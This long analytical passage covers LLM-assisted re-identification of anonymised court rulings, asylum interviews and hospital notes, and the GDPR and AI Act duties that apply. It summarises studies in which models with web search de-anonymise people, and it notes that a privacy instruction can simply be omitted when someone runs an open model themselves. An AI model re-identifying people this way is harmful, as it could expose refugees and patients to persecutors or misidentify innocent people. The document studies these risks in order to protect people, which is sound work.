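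Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, asked 54 law students to undo the anonymisation of 50 German rulings, using public internet sources and at most 35 minutes per ruling. The courts had hidden 484 details, such as names, cities and dates. The students thought they had recovered 184 of them, and the researchers found sources to check 120 of these. Several students worked on each ruling, and of the 294 individual answers that the researchers could check, 262 were right. An attempt took 33 minutes on average and cost €7 in pay. News reports and people's own websites were the most common sources. Often the court had left in a fact that revealed a hidden detail. For example, a ruling might hide an athlete's name but say that the athlete came fifth in a particular tournament.

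These figures do not measure how many people the students identified, because names of people were harder to recover than names of cities. The researchers also chose the rulings to cover a range of anonymisation methods and left out the administrative courts, which hear asylum cases in Germany. An asylum seeker is less likely than a company director to have a website or appear in the news, but an asylum ruling usually reveals much more about a person's life than a ruling in a contract dispute does.

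Deuber and colleagues argue that €7 and half an hour must legally count as reasonable effort, because otherwise almost everything would be anonymous. They suggest that after one court employee anonymises a ruling, a colleague should briefly try to undo the anonymisation. A similar check would suit the AI tools that German courts increasingly use to anonymise rulings. The computational linguist Stephanie Evert argues in heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans* that such tools should be fully automatic and strictly evaluated.

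Early tests of language models on court rulings were more reassuring. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) ran several models on 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and the court checked the models' plausible guesses. The models identified one person. However, the researchers tested GPT-4, the most capable model, on only 50 of the rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy.

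Nyffenegger and colleagues then tested seven rulings they had matched to news reports by hand. No model could name anyone from the ruling alone. When a RAG system gave GPT-4 access to roughly 2,000 newspaper articles, it identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name of only one. They concluded that the risk was minimal in most cases "for now". Two years later, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited their study as evidence of low risk.

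Charpentier and Lison also tested their system for filling in blanks on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Using legal summaries and other background documents, it ranked the right person in the top ten of 127 names about a third of the time, compared with 28% before it filled in any blanks. When the background documents included the original ruling, the figure was about 60%.

### What newer models change

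Models can now search the web on their own. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, collected public information about 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They had an LLM write a fictional interview with each person that hinted at this information, removed the direct identifiers, and asked other models to identify the speaker.

The five best set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people, and two of these set-ups used openly available models. Three openly available models named 15% to 28% of the people without web search. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the names that the model marked as high-confidence were right.

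The researchers tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. The table shows the average success rate of 12 set-ups.

| Defence | People named correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 62% |
| Masking passages that a model had learned to recognise as revealing | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

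After the standard masking, at least one model could still name the speaker in 85% of the interviews. False details protected the speakers better, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A court or hospital could hardly use false details, because they would falsify the record.

The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect, but people who run an openly available model on their own computers can leave it out. GPT-4's apparent tendency to avoid identifying people in the Swiss study therefore offers little protection against a foreign state today.

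Everyone in the test had a public web page, and the interviews drew on those pages, so the 48% is not an estimate for refugees. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%), but they could not tell how many people they had missed. These interviews came from the same collection in which Lermen and colleagues had identified nine scientists.

Most refugees have probably left fewer traces online than the people in these tests. But the state a refugee fled may have its own registers of conscripts, prisoners and identity cards, and a test based on web searches cannot measure what that state could find out.

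Wrong answers could also do harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, 82% of its answers named a specific wrong person. An official who trusted such an answer might arrest that person or question their family.

### Who might be looking

Several kinds of people might try to find a refugee, and they may start with different information.

| Who | What they may already know | How they might get the record |
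|---|---|---|
| State of origin | Military or prison files, relatives' names | Hacking, an informant or the host government |
| Traffickers | Route, dates, debts, relatives' phone numbers | A bribed employee or stolen data |
| Violent partner or relative | Life story, illnesses, scars | A copied letter or a contact at the clinic |
| Member of the same community | Home village, religion, family ties | Work as an interpreter or clerk |

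Different parties can also work together to identify someone. The EDPB points out that friends and relatives may be able to supply identifying information even if they have no access to the data themselves. For example, an intelligence agency that had stolen a set of coded notes could pay or threaten someone in the exile community to say whom they describe. The assessor has to consider how likely such a sequence of events is, and how much the identification is worth to whoever is looking, because that value can offset the cost. A government that badly wants to find a dissident may spend far more than the few dollars that an automated web search costs.

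The CJEU allows a hospital to ignore illegal methods of identifying people, such as breaking into its systems, if nobody is likely to use them in practice. But the EDPB notes that the Court said this in cases about parties whom the law effectively restrained. In one of the Board's examples, a media company wants to share anonymised information with a local authority. The company can assume that the authority will obey the law, but it cannot assume the same of people outside the EU. They might intercept the information and then break into the company's poorly protected servers to find out whom it describes. Similar break-ins have already happened, so the information is not anonymous from those people's perspective. The company decides to improve its security and test again.

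Under the same guidelines, access to data protected by appropriate security counts as reasonably likely only for authorised users. A hospital with strong security might therefore leave foreign agencies out of its assessment. Whether that is justified depends on how well such security works against a skilled attacker.

### The Red Cross intrusion

On 9 November 2021, hackers broke into servers that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies used to reunite families. The servers held the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their relatives and detainees (ICRC, 2022). People had provided their data specifically to find their families or learn what had happened to them, according to *Cyber security incident* (ICRC, 2022).

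The hackers got in through a critical flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched. They then posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them read the data even though it was encrypted. Seventy days after the break-in, the ICRC established what had happened.

The attackers had written code specifically for these servers and used tools associated with what the ICRC calls advanced persistent threat groups, which are typically states or groups that states sponsor. The ICRC does not know who the attackers were or what they wanted. They demanded no ransom, and by June 2022 the ICRC knew of no publication or sale of the data, though it had to presume that the attackers had copied it. In its first statement, the ICRC appealed to them not to share, sell or use the data.

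This shows that an aid organisation with encryption and several layers of security can lose control of its data to a capable attacker, though it does not prove that a state was looking for refugees. A hospital that stores coded notes on one server and the list of codes on another could lose both to an intruder with administrator rights. A stolen list of names and locations could also help the thief identify people in other organisations' records, including notes that were anonymous before the theft.

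### The Rohingya registration

The country that refugees fled can also receive their data from the country that shelters them. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh to escape atrocities. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began registering them jointly, collecting fingerprints, iris scans, photographs, and details of their families and places of origin. Refugees received a Smart Card, an identity card they needed to get food, health care and other aid.

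According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar approved about 42,000 people. UNHCR said it played no part in drawing up the lists but confirmed that the data in lists from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration.

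Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. All but one said UNHCR staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Twenty-one later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and they all went into hiding in other camps. One man said his name was also on a Myanmar government list of suspected militants, and he feared the approval was a trap. When the report came out, Bangladesh had not forced any refugee in the camps to return to Myanmar.

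UNHCR rejected this account in a statement on 15 June 2021. It said staff had asked refugees separately whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, had counselled them in their own languages, and had confirmed each family's consent at least twice before anyone signed. It also said families who refused received the same aid. The 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had not signed a form. Staff had given them a printed receipt with a box showing whether Myanmar could receive their data. The receipt was only in English, which just three of them could read. One man said he found "yes" ticked although nobody had asked him.

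Interviews with 24 people cannot show how staff treated hundreds of thousands, especially since most of the 24 were on the lists Myanmar had approved. But some of the evidence does not depend on their memories. Human Rights Watch saw the English-only receipt, and in November 2018 a UNHCR official told Reuters that the data collection was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says Reuters quoted the official selectively, but accepts that a more thorough explanation might have helped some refugees.

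Neither this case nor the Red Cross intrusion involved an LLM, and in both cases the records contained names. They show how refugees' data can reach people it was not meant for, but they are not evidence of how easily someone could re-identify a cleaned record. An LLM would make more difference to files that consist mainly of prose. Searching thousands of asylum interviews for people from one village who criticised the government used to take many readers, but software can now do it quickly.

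### Consent from people who need help

The one man who remembered UNHCR asking him about Myanmar had agreed, but he told Human Rights Watch, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card." UNHCR says he could have refused and still received the card. Even if that is right, he did not consent freely if he believed he had to agree to get it. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that refugees might think their aid depended on giving their biometric data.

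UNHCR's guidance for deciding refugee claims requires that people understand what will happen to their data and be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. Staff must ask again before giving the data to another third party or using it for a purpose the person would not have expected. By this standard, a refugee who agreed to an interview about housing has arguably not agreed to let an LLM company process the transcript.

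It would also be hard to explain to refugees what they were agreeing to. A caseworker would have to describe, often through an interpreter, how someone might recover text from embeddings or how a model might repeat its training data. Withdrawing consent later would be difficult too, because the organisation could delete the transcript and its vectors but might have to retrain any model trained on them. Asylum seekers are also unlikely to object to an official's use of the software when their future depends on that official.

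Human Rights Watch recommends that agencies collect data for aid and data for return separately, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases. This makes it clearer that people can refuse to give data for return without losing aid. Publishing the number of refusals would help outsiders judge whether people had a real choice. UNHCR said the vast majority of the Rohingya had agreed, but did not say how many had refused.

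Aid workers still need to know who is ill and which families belong together. But signed consent from someone who depends on them is weak evidence that a particular use of data is acceptable, so they need to limit what they collect and share even when everyone signs.

### Why UN agencies follow their own rules

If a German hospital misuses a refugee's data, she can complain to a data protection authority, which can order the hospital to stop. She has no such remedy against UNHCR. The UN Charter and a 1946 convention protect the UN from legal proceedings in its member states and make its archives inviolable, so that governments cannot use their courts or police to interfere with its work. UN agencies therefore apply their own data protection rules instead of the GDPR.

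This immunity can protect refugees, because a host government has no right to seize UNHCR's files on them. But it also means UNHCR largely polices itself. Its policy requires staff to tell people, in a language they understand, why UNHCR is collecting their data and whether anyone else will receive it. Staff must also assess the impact on data protection before agreeing to a transfer that might harm people. Under separate guidelines, UNHCR should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of the country of origin.

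UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not carried out a "full-fledged" impact assessment in Bangladesh, but had made several risk assessments and written safeguards into its agreement with the government. It could not release the agreement without Bangladesh's permission. A former senior employee said in 2021 that the agency had no procedures for enforcing its policy and generally did not carry out impact assessments. He said the policy aimed to match the GDPR, but staff fell short of it in practice. This is one person's view, and practice may have changed since.

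The UN's immunity does not cover everyone who works with it. A European hospital or charity must still comply with the GDPR when it sends a refugee's file to UNHCR.

### Harm to people whom the data does not name

A report about a group can reveal something about each of its members. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that everyone in the team answered an anonymous survey and that nobody scored the company's culture above 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that every member is critical, so the result relates to each of them. Similarly, suppose an aid organisation reports that all nine people who reached a camp from a certain village had deserted from the army. An official who knows which nine people left the village learns that each of them deserted. The statement names nobody, but it is personal data if such an official could realistically read it.

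An LLM that summarises interviews can easily produce a statement that is true of every member of a small group. A filter that looks for names would not stop it, so someone has to check the summaries for such statements.

Other reports can cause harm even though they reveal nothing about any particular person. Suppose the organisation interviews 200 refugees from one region and publishes that 60% of them left by the same mountain crossing. Leaving out any one person would barely change this figure, so it could well be anonymous under the EDPB's criteria. But the government could use it to close the crossing and trap people who never gave an interview. The GDPR would not prevent this, because it protects only identifiable individuals. The organisation would have to decide whether publishing the figure was worth the danger.

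## GDPR duties when the data is still personal

If people can still be identified from a file, an organisation that processes it with an LLM must comply with the GDPR until it has deleted every copy. Many of its duties apply before it gives the model any data.

### Who is responsible

The controller has most of the duties. A hospital that decides to summarise its notes with a hosted LLM is a controller, and the company that runs the model on the hospital's instructions is a processor. The processor's own duties, listed in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, include keeping the data secure, recording what it does with the data, reporting breaches to the hospital and following the rules on transfers outside the EU.

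Under Article 28(10) GDPR, a company that uses a hospital's prompts to improve its own products is a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. It needs its own legal basis for that use.

Organisations that jointly decide why and how to process data are joint controllers (Article 26) and must agree who will answer people's requests. The CJEU has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. A donor that tells a refugee charity which details to collect in interviews and how to analyse them might therefore share responsibility for the interview data, even if it never sees that data.

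### A legal basis and an exemption

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Article 9 also prohibits the use of special category data unless an exemption applies, so a medical or asylum project normally needs both a legal basis and an exemption. The table shows the most likely combinations.

| Use | Legal basis | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A public hospital summarises notes for treatment | Public task | Health care, under a duty of secrecy |
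| An asylum authority summarises interviews | Public task | Substantial public interest, under a specific law |
| A university studies hospital notes | Public task or consent | Research under a specific law, or explicit consent |
| A charity analyses casework notes | Legitimate interest or consent | Often only explicit consent |

The charity is in the most difficult position because people who depend on it may not feel free to refuse. The exemptions for research and substantial public interest require EU or national legislation with safeguards, so an authority can't rely on them just by declaring that its software serves the public. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so a project allowed in one country may need changes in another.

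Removing names from such records needs both too. The EDPB's draft also expects organisations to be open about anonymisation and to document their method.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks, but a private company can if it meets three conditions that the EDPB sets out in its draft guidelines on web scraping. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. If synthetic or anonymous data would be enough, the company fails the second condition.

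### Limits on purpose and quantity

An organisation may use personal data only for the purpose it specified at collection or for a compatible one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the organisation's relationship with the person, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards.

Summarising a patient's notes for her own doctor serves the purpose for which the hospital wrote them. Using the notes to train a product for other hospitals is much harder to justify on these criteria. Using asylum interviews to train software that looks for false claims would be harder still to justify, because applicants must give an interview to seek protection, and the software could contribute to the refusal of their own claim or someone else's.

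Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits an organisation to the data it needs, and this applies to every prompt. A doctor who wants a letter translated does not need to send the patient's name and number, so the hospital's software can replace them with a code and restore them in the translation. The letter usually remains personal data, but the LLM company receives less information about the patient.

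### Telling people

Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from someone must tell them its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data, how long the data will be kept, whether it will be sent outside the EU, and what rights they have. If the organisation later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell them before it starts. A hospital that wants to train a model on ten years of notes may therefore have to contact many former patients.

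An asylum interview also contains data about people other than the applicant, such as a brother who deserted or a neighbour who hid the applicant. Article 14 normally requires the authority to inform them too, though a letter to the brother could put him in danger. The authority is exempt if informing them would be impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, for example by keeping their names out of prompts.

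### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale processing of special category data always requires one, so a hospital group or asylum authority that processes its files with an LLM will almost certainly need one.

The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce those risks. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. For an asylum tool, refugee organisations would be an obvious choice, since they may know of dangers that software engineers would miss. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

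The GDPR does not require controllers to publish the assessment, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a hospital has considered, for example, that someone could recover text from its vectors.

### Contracts and transfers outside the EU

Article 28 requires a contract between controller and processor. The contract must limit processing to the controller's documented instructions, bind the processor's staff to confidentiality, and give the controller a say over subcontractors. It must also require the processor to help the controller answer people's requests to exercise their data rights, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

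Some providers of hosted LLMs keep prompts for a time to detect misuse, and a reviewer at a subcontractor might read them. A hospital should find out how long its provider keeps prompts, who can open them and whether the hospital can switch this storage off. It should also explicitly prohibit the provider from training on them.

If the provider is outside the EU, or has staff outside the EU who can open the data, the hospital must also follow the transfer rules in Articles 44 to 49. The simplest route is a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. A 2023 decision covers American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. However, the CJEU struck down both of that decision's predecessors, so a hospital would do well to have another arrangement ready.

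That arrangement is usually a set of standard contractual clauses. The CJEU's 2020 judgment in *Schrems II* requires exporters to check whether the destination's laws, especially those on surveillance, would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses. Certification is another option, and according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the Board has recognised Europrivacy as a tool for transfers to companies outside Europe that are not subject to the GDPR.

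Choosing a data centre in Frankfurt does not fully protect the data from disclosure to American authorities if the provider has an American parent, because an American court could order the parent to hand over data it controls. Article 48 of the GDPR limits the effect of such orders in the EU, but the company could then face conflicting duties under American and EU law.

EU asylum law adds a stricter rule for refugees. Authorities must not tell an alleged persecutor that someone has applied for asylum, even if the transfer rules might allow it.

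### Security and breaches

Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. If a breach occurs, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also inform the people affected, unless encryption or a similar measure makes the data unreadable to the intruder.

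Attackers can often recover the gist of a passage from its embedding vector, so embedding does not reliably make data unreadable in this sense. A hospital that loses a vector store would have to judge the risk by what someone could recover from it.

The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to EU digital law, would relax the duty to notify the authority of data breaches. Organisations would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). This would reduce paperwork after minor incidents. But a hospital that wrongly thought its coded notes were safe might not report a breach, and nobody outside the hospital would have reason to check.

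### Access, correction and deletion

People can ask for a copy of their data (Article 15), have mistakes corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted (Article 17). The controller normally has one month to respond. In an LLM pipeline, one patient's request can involve several copies of her data.

| Copy | Access | Correction | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Provide the notes | Amend them or add a statement | Delete them, unless the law requires the hospital to keep them |
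| Vectors | Provide the passages they represent | Embed the corrected passages | Delete the vectors and their backups |
| Answers and logs | Provide the summaries and prompts about her | Correct or withdraw the summaries | Delete them or let a short storage period expire |
| Weights | Test what the model reveals about her | Retrain, or stop it from repeating the mistake | Retrain without her records |

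The CJEU held in *FT v DW* (2023) that a patient has a right to a first copy of her medical records free of charge, without giving a reason. The same right covers an LLM's summary of those records if the hospital keeps it, because the summary is also information about her. An embedding, such as a list of 768 numbers computed from a passage in her records, would be no use to her, so the hospital should give her the passage instead.

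The right to deletion has large exceptions. German doctors and hospitals, for example, must generally keep treatment records for ten years after the treatment ends. But that duty does not justify keeping vectors or chat logs for as long. Records are hardest to correct or delete in model weights, because methods for removing them without retraining are still unreliable.

If the controller relies on a public task or legitimate interest, people can also object to the processing under Article 21. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. This right is most useful before training, when the hospital can leave the records out. If the hospital announces the training only afterwards, an objection may require it to retrain the model.

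A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes still has these duties. Article 11 relaxes them for a controller that can no longer tell whose data it has, but a hospital with the list matching codes to patients can still find a patient's records.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing asylum. EU or national law can authorise such decisions, but if they use special category data, the law must also provide safeguards and serve a substantial public interest. Otherwise, these decisions require the person's explicit consent.

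An organisation cannot always avoid this rule on automated decisions by having an employee approve the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it calculated a score for a bank, if the bank relied heavily on that score in deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to software that scores an asylum seeker's credibility if officials usually follow the score.

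A summary is different because it does not recommend an outcome. But if an official decides a claim from the summary without looking at the transcript, the human contribution to the decision is very small. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, but EDRi reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop this change.

### Using records for research

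The GDPR gives researchers more freedom if they apply safeguards. Article 89 requires them to minimise the data, and to use pseudonymised or anonymous records if these are good enough for the study. EU or national law may limit people's rights to access or correct their data, or to object to its use, if these rights would seriously impair the research.

The draft Guidelines 1/2026, which the EDPB (2026) adopted in April, propose six factors for recognising the genuine scientific research that can benefit from these rules. Activities that meet all six can be presumed to qualify. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, note that the guidelines cover commercial research and research that uses AI. A hospital that fine-tunes a model just to write its letters faster may struggle to qualify. It would have a stronger case if it tested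 the model systematically and published the results.

The Board presumes that research is compatible with whatever purpose the data was collected for. A hospital can therefore skip the compatibility test, but it must still check that its original legal basis is suitable for the research, according to Digital Watch.

Researchers who do not yet know their exact purposes can ask for broad consent to a defined area of research. They can also ask for consent to each new project. Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research*, a law firm's summary, adds that nobody may store data for research in general without specifying the area. A hospital could therefore ask patients to allow diabetes research, but it could not keep their notes indefinitely in case an AI project needed them.

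According to Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026), the guidelines do not cover other EU or national laws on research, or the specific rules on health data. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal may change the law they explain. Tampere University's consultation response noted that the proposal would treat scientific research as a legitimate interest and add an exemption from the duty to inform people. The university asked the EDPB to confirm that the guidelines follow the existing GDPR until any change takes effect.

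### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation will give researchers another way to obtain medical records, by applying to a national health data access body for a permit. Hospitals and other holders will then have to supply the data, which researchers will analyse in a secure computing environment. Researchers will receive anonymised data unless their purpose requires pseudonymised data.

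The permitted purposes include scientific research, which covers training and testing AI systems. The regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm people, so an asylum authority could not use it to look for reasons to refuse someone asylum. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but a refugee can use this right only if someone explains it to her in a language she understands.

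Researchers may take only non-personal data out of the secure environment. This could be a problem for those who train LLMs there, because a model's weights can contain personal data. They would have to show that the model is anonymous before downloading it.

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of the rules on research and other secondary uses apply only from 26 March 2029. The rules for some categories of data, including genomic data, apply from March 2031. Until then, researchers need to use existing national procedures.

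### The Home Office tools

The two British asylum tools show how several of these duties work in practice, although UK law applies to them. The tool that summarises interviews uses GPT-4o and has been in general use since April 2026.

Lawyers commissioned by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group examined the tools in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. They understand that the ministry does not tell applicants about the tools or show them the summaries. If so, they argue, the ministry is breaching the UK GDPR's rules on transparency and notice, and people's rights to see and correct their data. An inaccurate summary would also breach the accuracy principle. UK law contains an exemption for cases in which these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the lawyers could not foresee how it would apply here. It is hard to see how learning that software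 had summarised an interview would help an applicant evade immigration control.

The lawyers also complain that the ministry has not published an impact assessment. The ministry may have carried one out, but outsiders cannot easily evaluate the tools without seeing it.

The Home Office has answered some of the criticism. In its evaluation, it maintains that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". It also says it completed equality assessments that show it complied with its legal duties. When Open Rights Group asked about training data, the Home Office replied in February 2026 that this was proprietary information belonging to the companies that created it. It had earlier refused a separate request asking whether it would list the tools in the government's public register of algorithms, saying the request was too onerous.

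The first reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that software decides asylum claims. The lawyers do not think caseworkers have handed over their decisions, and they see no problem if a caseworker uses the summary and still considers the full transcript. But the duty to inform applicants applies even when a person makes every decision.

It is also unclear how thoroughly caseworkers read the transcripts. In the pilot, the tool saved 23 minutes per case, or 32% of the reviewing time, which implies that reviews fell from about 72 minutes to about 49. Some of the saving may be harmless, because users described the summary as a refresher on a case they already knew. However, the more time the tool saves on a first reading, the more likely caseworkers are to rely on the summary for details.

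The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions in the samples that reviewers checked. This does not show how faulty summaries affect decisions, because specialists had checked every summary and removed the faulty 9% before caseworkers used the rest. If the error rate has not changed and the Home Office no longer checks every summary, about one in eleven of the summaries caseworkers use would contain an error or a gap.

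The summaries in the pilot also lacked references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and the ministry said it could reconsider this. Without references, a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search the whole transcript. Adding them and giving each applicant a copy of the summary would help catch mistakes, since the applicant knows best whether the summary is right.

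### Asylum tools in the EU

The best-known asylum tools in the EU predate today's LLMs and do narrower jobs, but they raise some of the same problems. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software that estimates where an applicant comes from based on a sample of their speech. An applicant whose dialect it misidentifies may have to prove that she is telling the truth about her origins. The Dutch immigration service's Case Matcher tool searches earlier files for similar accounts, which uses other refugees' stories for a purpose they may not have expected.

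An EU authority that introduced a tool like the Home Office's would need a clear legal basis for it. The German bill on AI in migration administration is meant to create one for some uses. EU law also lets applicants comment on errors in the record of their interview. This safeguard would lose much of its value if the official then worked from an LLM's summary the applicant had never seen.

### What the AI Act adds

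The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies alongside the GDPR and covers AI systems even when they process anonymous data. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence.

A system that performs only a preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people or poses a significant risk to their rights, for instance by materially influencing a decision. The supplier of a summary tool might argue that the exemption applies, but an interview summary that an official reads before deciding a claim could well materially influence that decision.

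Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that requires an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Systems that prioritise emergency patients are also listed as high-risk. A tool that only finds passages in a patient's chart may fall outside these categories, while one that recommends treatment is more likely to be covered.

Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell people if it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This last duty would give asylum seekers in the EU a right to be notified, separate from the one in the GDPR.

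Users must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Bonn's hospital deletes its chats after 30 days. The two periods do not necessarily conflict, because a log can record that someone used the system without storing the whole prompt. A hospital should design its logs this way from the start, or it may end up keeping patients' details just to meet the logging requirement.

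EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties, and Cornelißen reports that the change has been in force since July 2026. For the listed uses, which include asylum, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems that were in use before the new dates, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. The GDPR's duties apply in the meantime.

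### Legitimate interest as a basis for AI

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal also included a new GDPR article that would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or run AI systems. The EDPB and EDPS saw no need for it, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a briefing on the negotiations. Member states also opposed it in April 2026, when Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on their second compromise text. By October they had changed their minds, and the Council's position includes it as Article 88bis.

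Cornelißen points out that AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, though its use for training is legally disputed. The new article would settle that dispute in principle, but companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The Council's text also requires safeguards and confirms the right to object, whichever legal basis a company uses.

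By contrast, the privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, that under the article companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who had never been their customers. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group adds that the safeguards in the article are already in the GDPR and would apply anyway.

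noyb is right that repeating existing safeguards adds little protection. Its claim that companies would win automatically is less certain, because on Cornelißen's reading the balancing test remains. But a court might give more weight to a company's interest in AI once lawmakers had expressly endorsed it. noyb also lists Germany among the article's supporters, although Germany voted against the Council's position as a whole. Germany may have supported this provision and rejected others.

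The Council defends the measures mainly on grounds of simplicity and growth. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government holds the Council presidency, said they would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White reports. His colleague Helen McEntee promised to maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Clearer rules could help a small European company that cannot afford a long legal dispute, but noyb expects large American companies to benefit most because they already hold the most data.

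Article 88bis would not by itself allow anyone to use special category data, because legitimate interest is not an exemption under Article 9. The Council has included a separate, narrower exemption for AI. As Cornelißen describes it, this exemption covers only residual sensitive data in training data that the company did not set out to collect. The company must delete any it finds. If that is technically impossible, it must stop the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching anyone else.

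This exemption could cover a patient's forum post that an AI company collected by accident along with millions of other web pages. It would hardly cover a collection of hospital notes or asylum interviews, because a company that obtains those does so for the sensitive data in them. Public hospitals and asylum authorities would gain little from Article 88bis, since they cannot use legitimate interest for their official tasks.

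A new Article 25a in the Council's text could matter more for medical records. It would state that pseudonymised data is not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in it, which largely follows the CJEU's judgment in *SRB*. Processors would still be covered by the GDPR, but an AI company that bought coded notes for its own training and could not identify the patients would not need a legal basis or an Article 9 exemption to use them. The hospital would still need both in order to share the notes, so the patients' main protection would be the hospital's decision whether to sell.

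## Assessing one pipeline from start to finish

This project is invented. A German hospital wants to know why some patients' diabetes stays poorly controlled. It removes the identifiers from 5,000 notes about 1,200 patients, replaces each patient number with a code, and keeps the original notes and the list of codes. It gives the cleaned notes to an independent research institute, which decides how to study them. The institute embeds the notes on its own computers, and its staff use an LLM hosted by an outside provider to ask questions about them. The institute also has the provider fine-tune a copy of the model on the notes. The patients include 40 refugees, one of whom is the Eritrean woman from the invented record.

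### Applying the three criteria

The EDPB recommends mapping the data first, because the criteria are unnecessary if the text still contains a name. Software alone would almost certainly leave some names in. At the error rate of the best prompt on the Texas cancer notes, it would miss about 1,750 mentions of names in 5,000 notes. Suppose the hospital has clerks read every note and remove whatever the software missed, which takes 250 hours at three minutes a note. Clerks also miss identifiers, but assume that these clerks find every direct one.

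The woman's note still fails all three criteria. No other note combines her origin, age, district and injuries, so hers fails No Record Isolation. Her asylum file probably describes the same journey and scars, so the note fails No Linkage. A neighbour who recognised her in the note would learn that she was beaten in detention. Nobody could work that out from the other records, so the note also fails No Inference.

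Whether the note is personal data for a particular holder now depends on who could realistically connect it to her.

### The verdict for each copy and holder

| Copy | Hospital | LLM provider | Institute | Outsider after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Personal: it has the originals | Receives only the passages in prompts and training files: as for the institute | Probably personal: some patients may be traceable online | Personal for anyone who knows a patient's story |
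| Vectors | Not held; personal if returned | Not held | Probably personal: the institute also has the text | Probably personal: an outsider can search them by meaning |
| Logs | Not held; personal if returned | As for the institute | Probably personal: they repeat passages from the notes | Personal for anyone who knows a patient's story |
| Answers | Not held; personal if it can match them to a patient | As for the institute | Probably personal if about one patient, probably anonymous if a count of many | As for the institute, but more people might recognise a patient |
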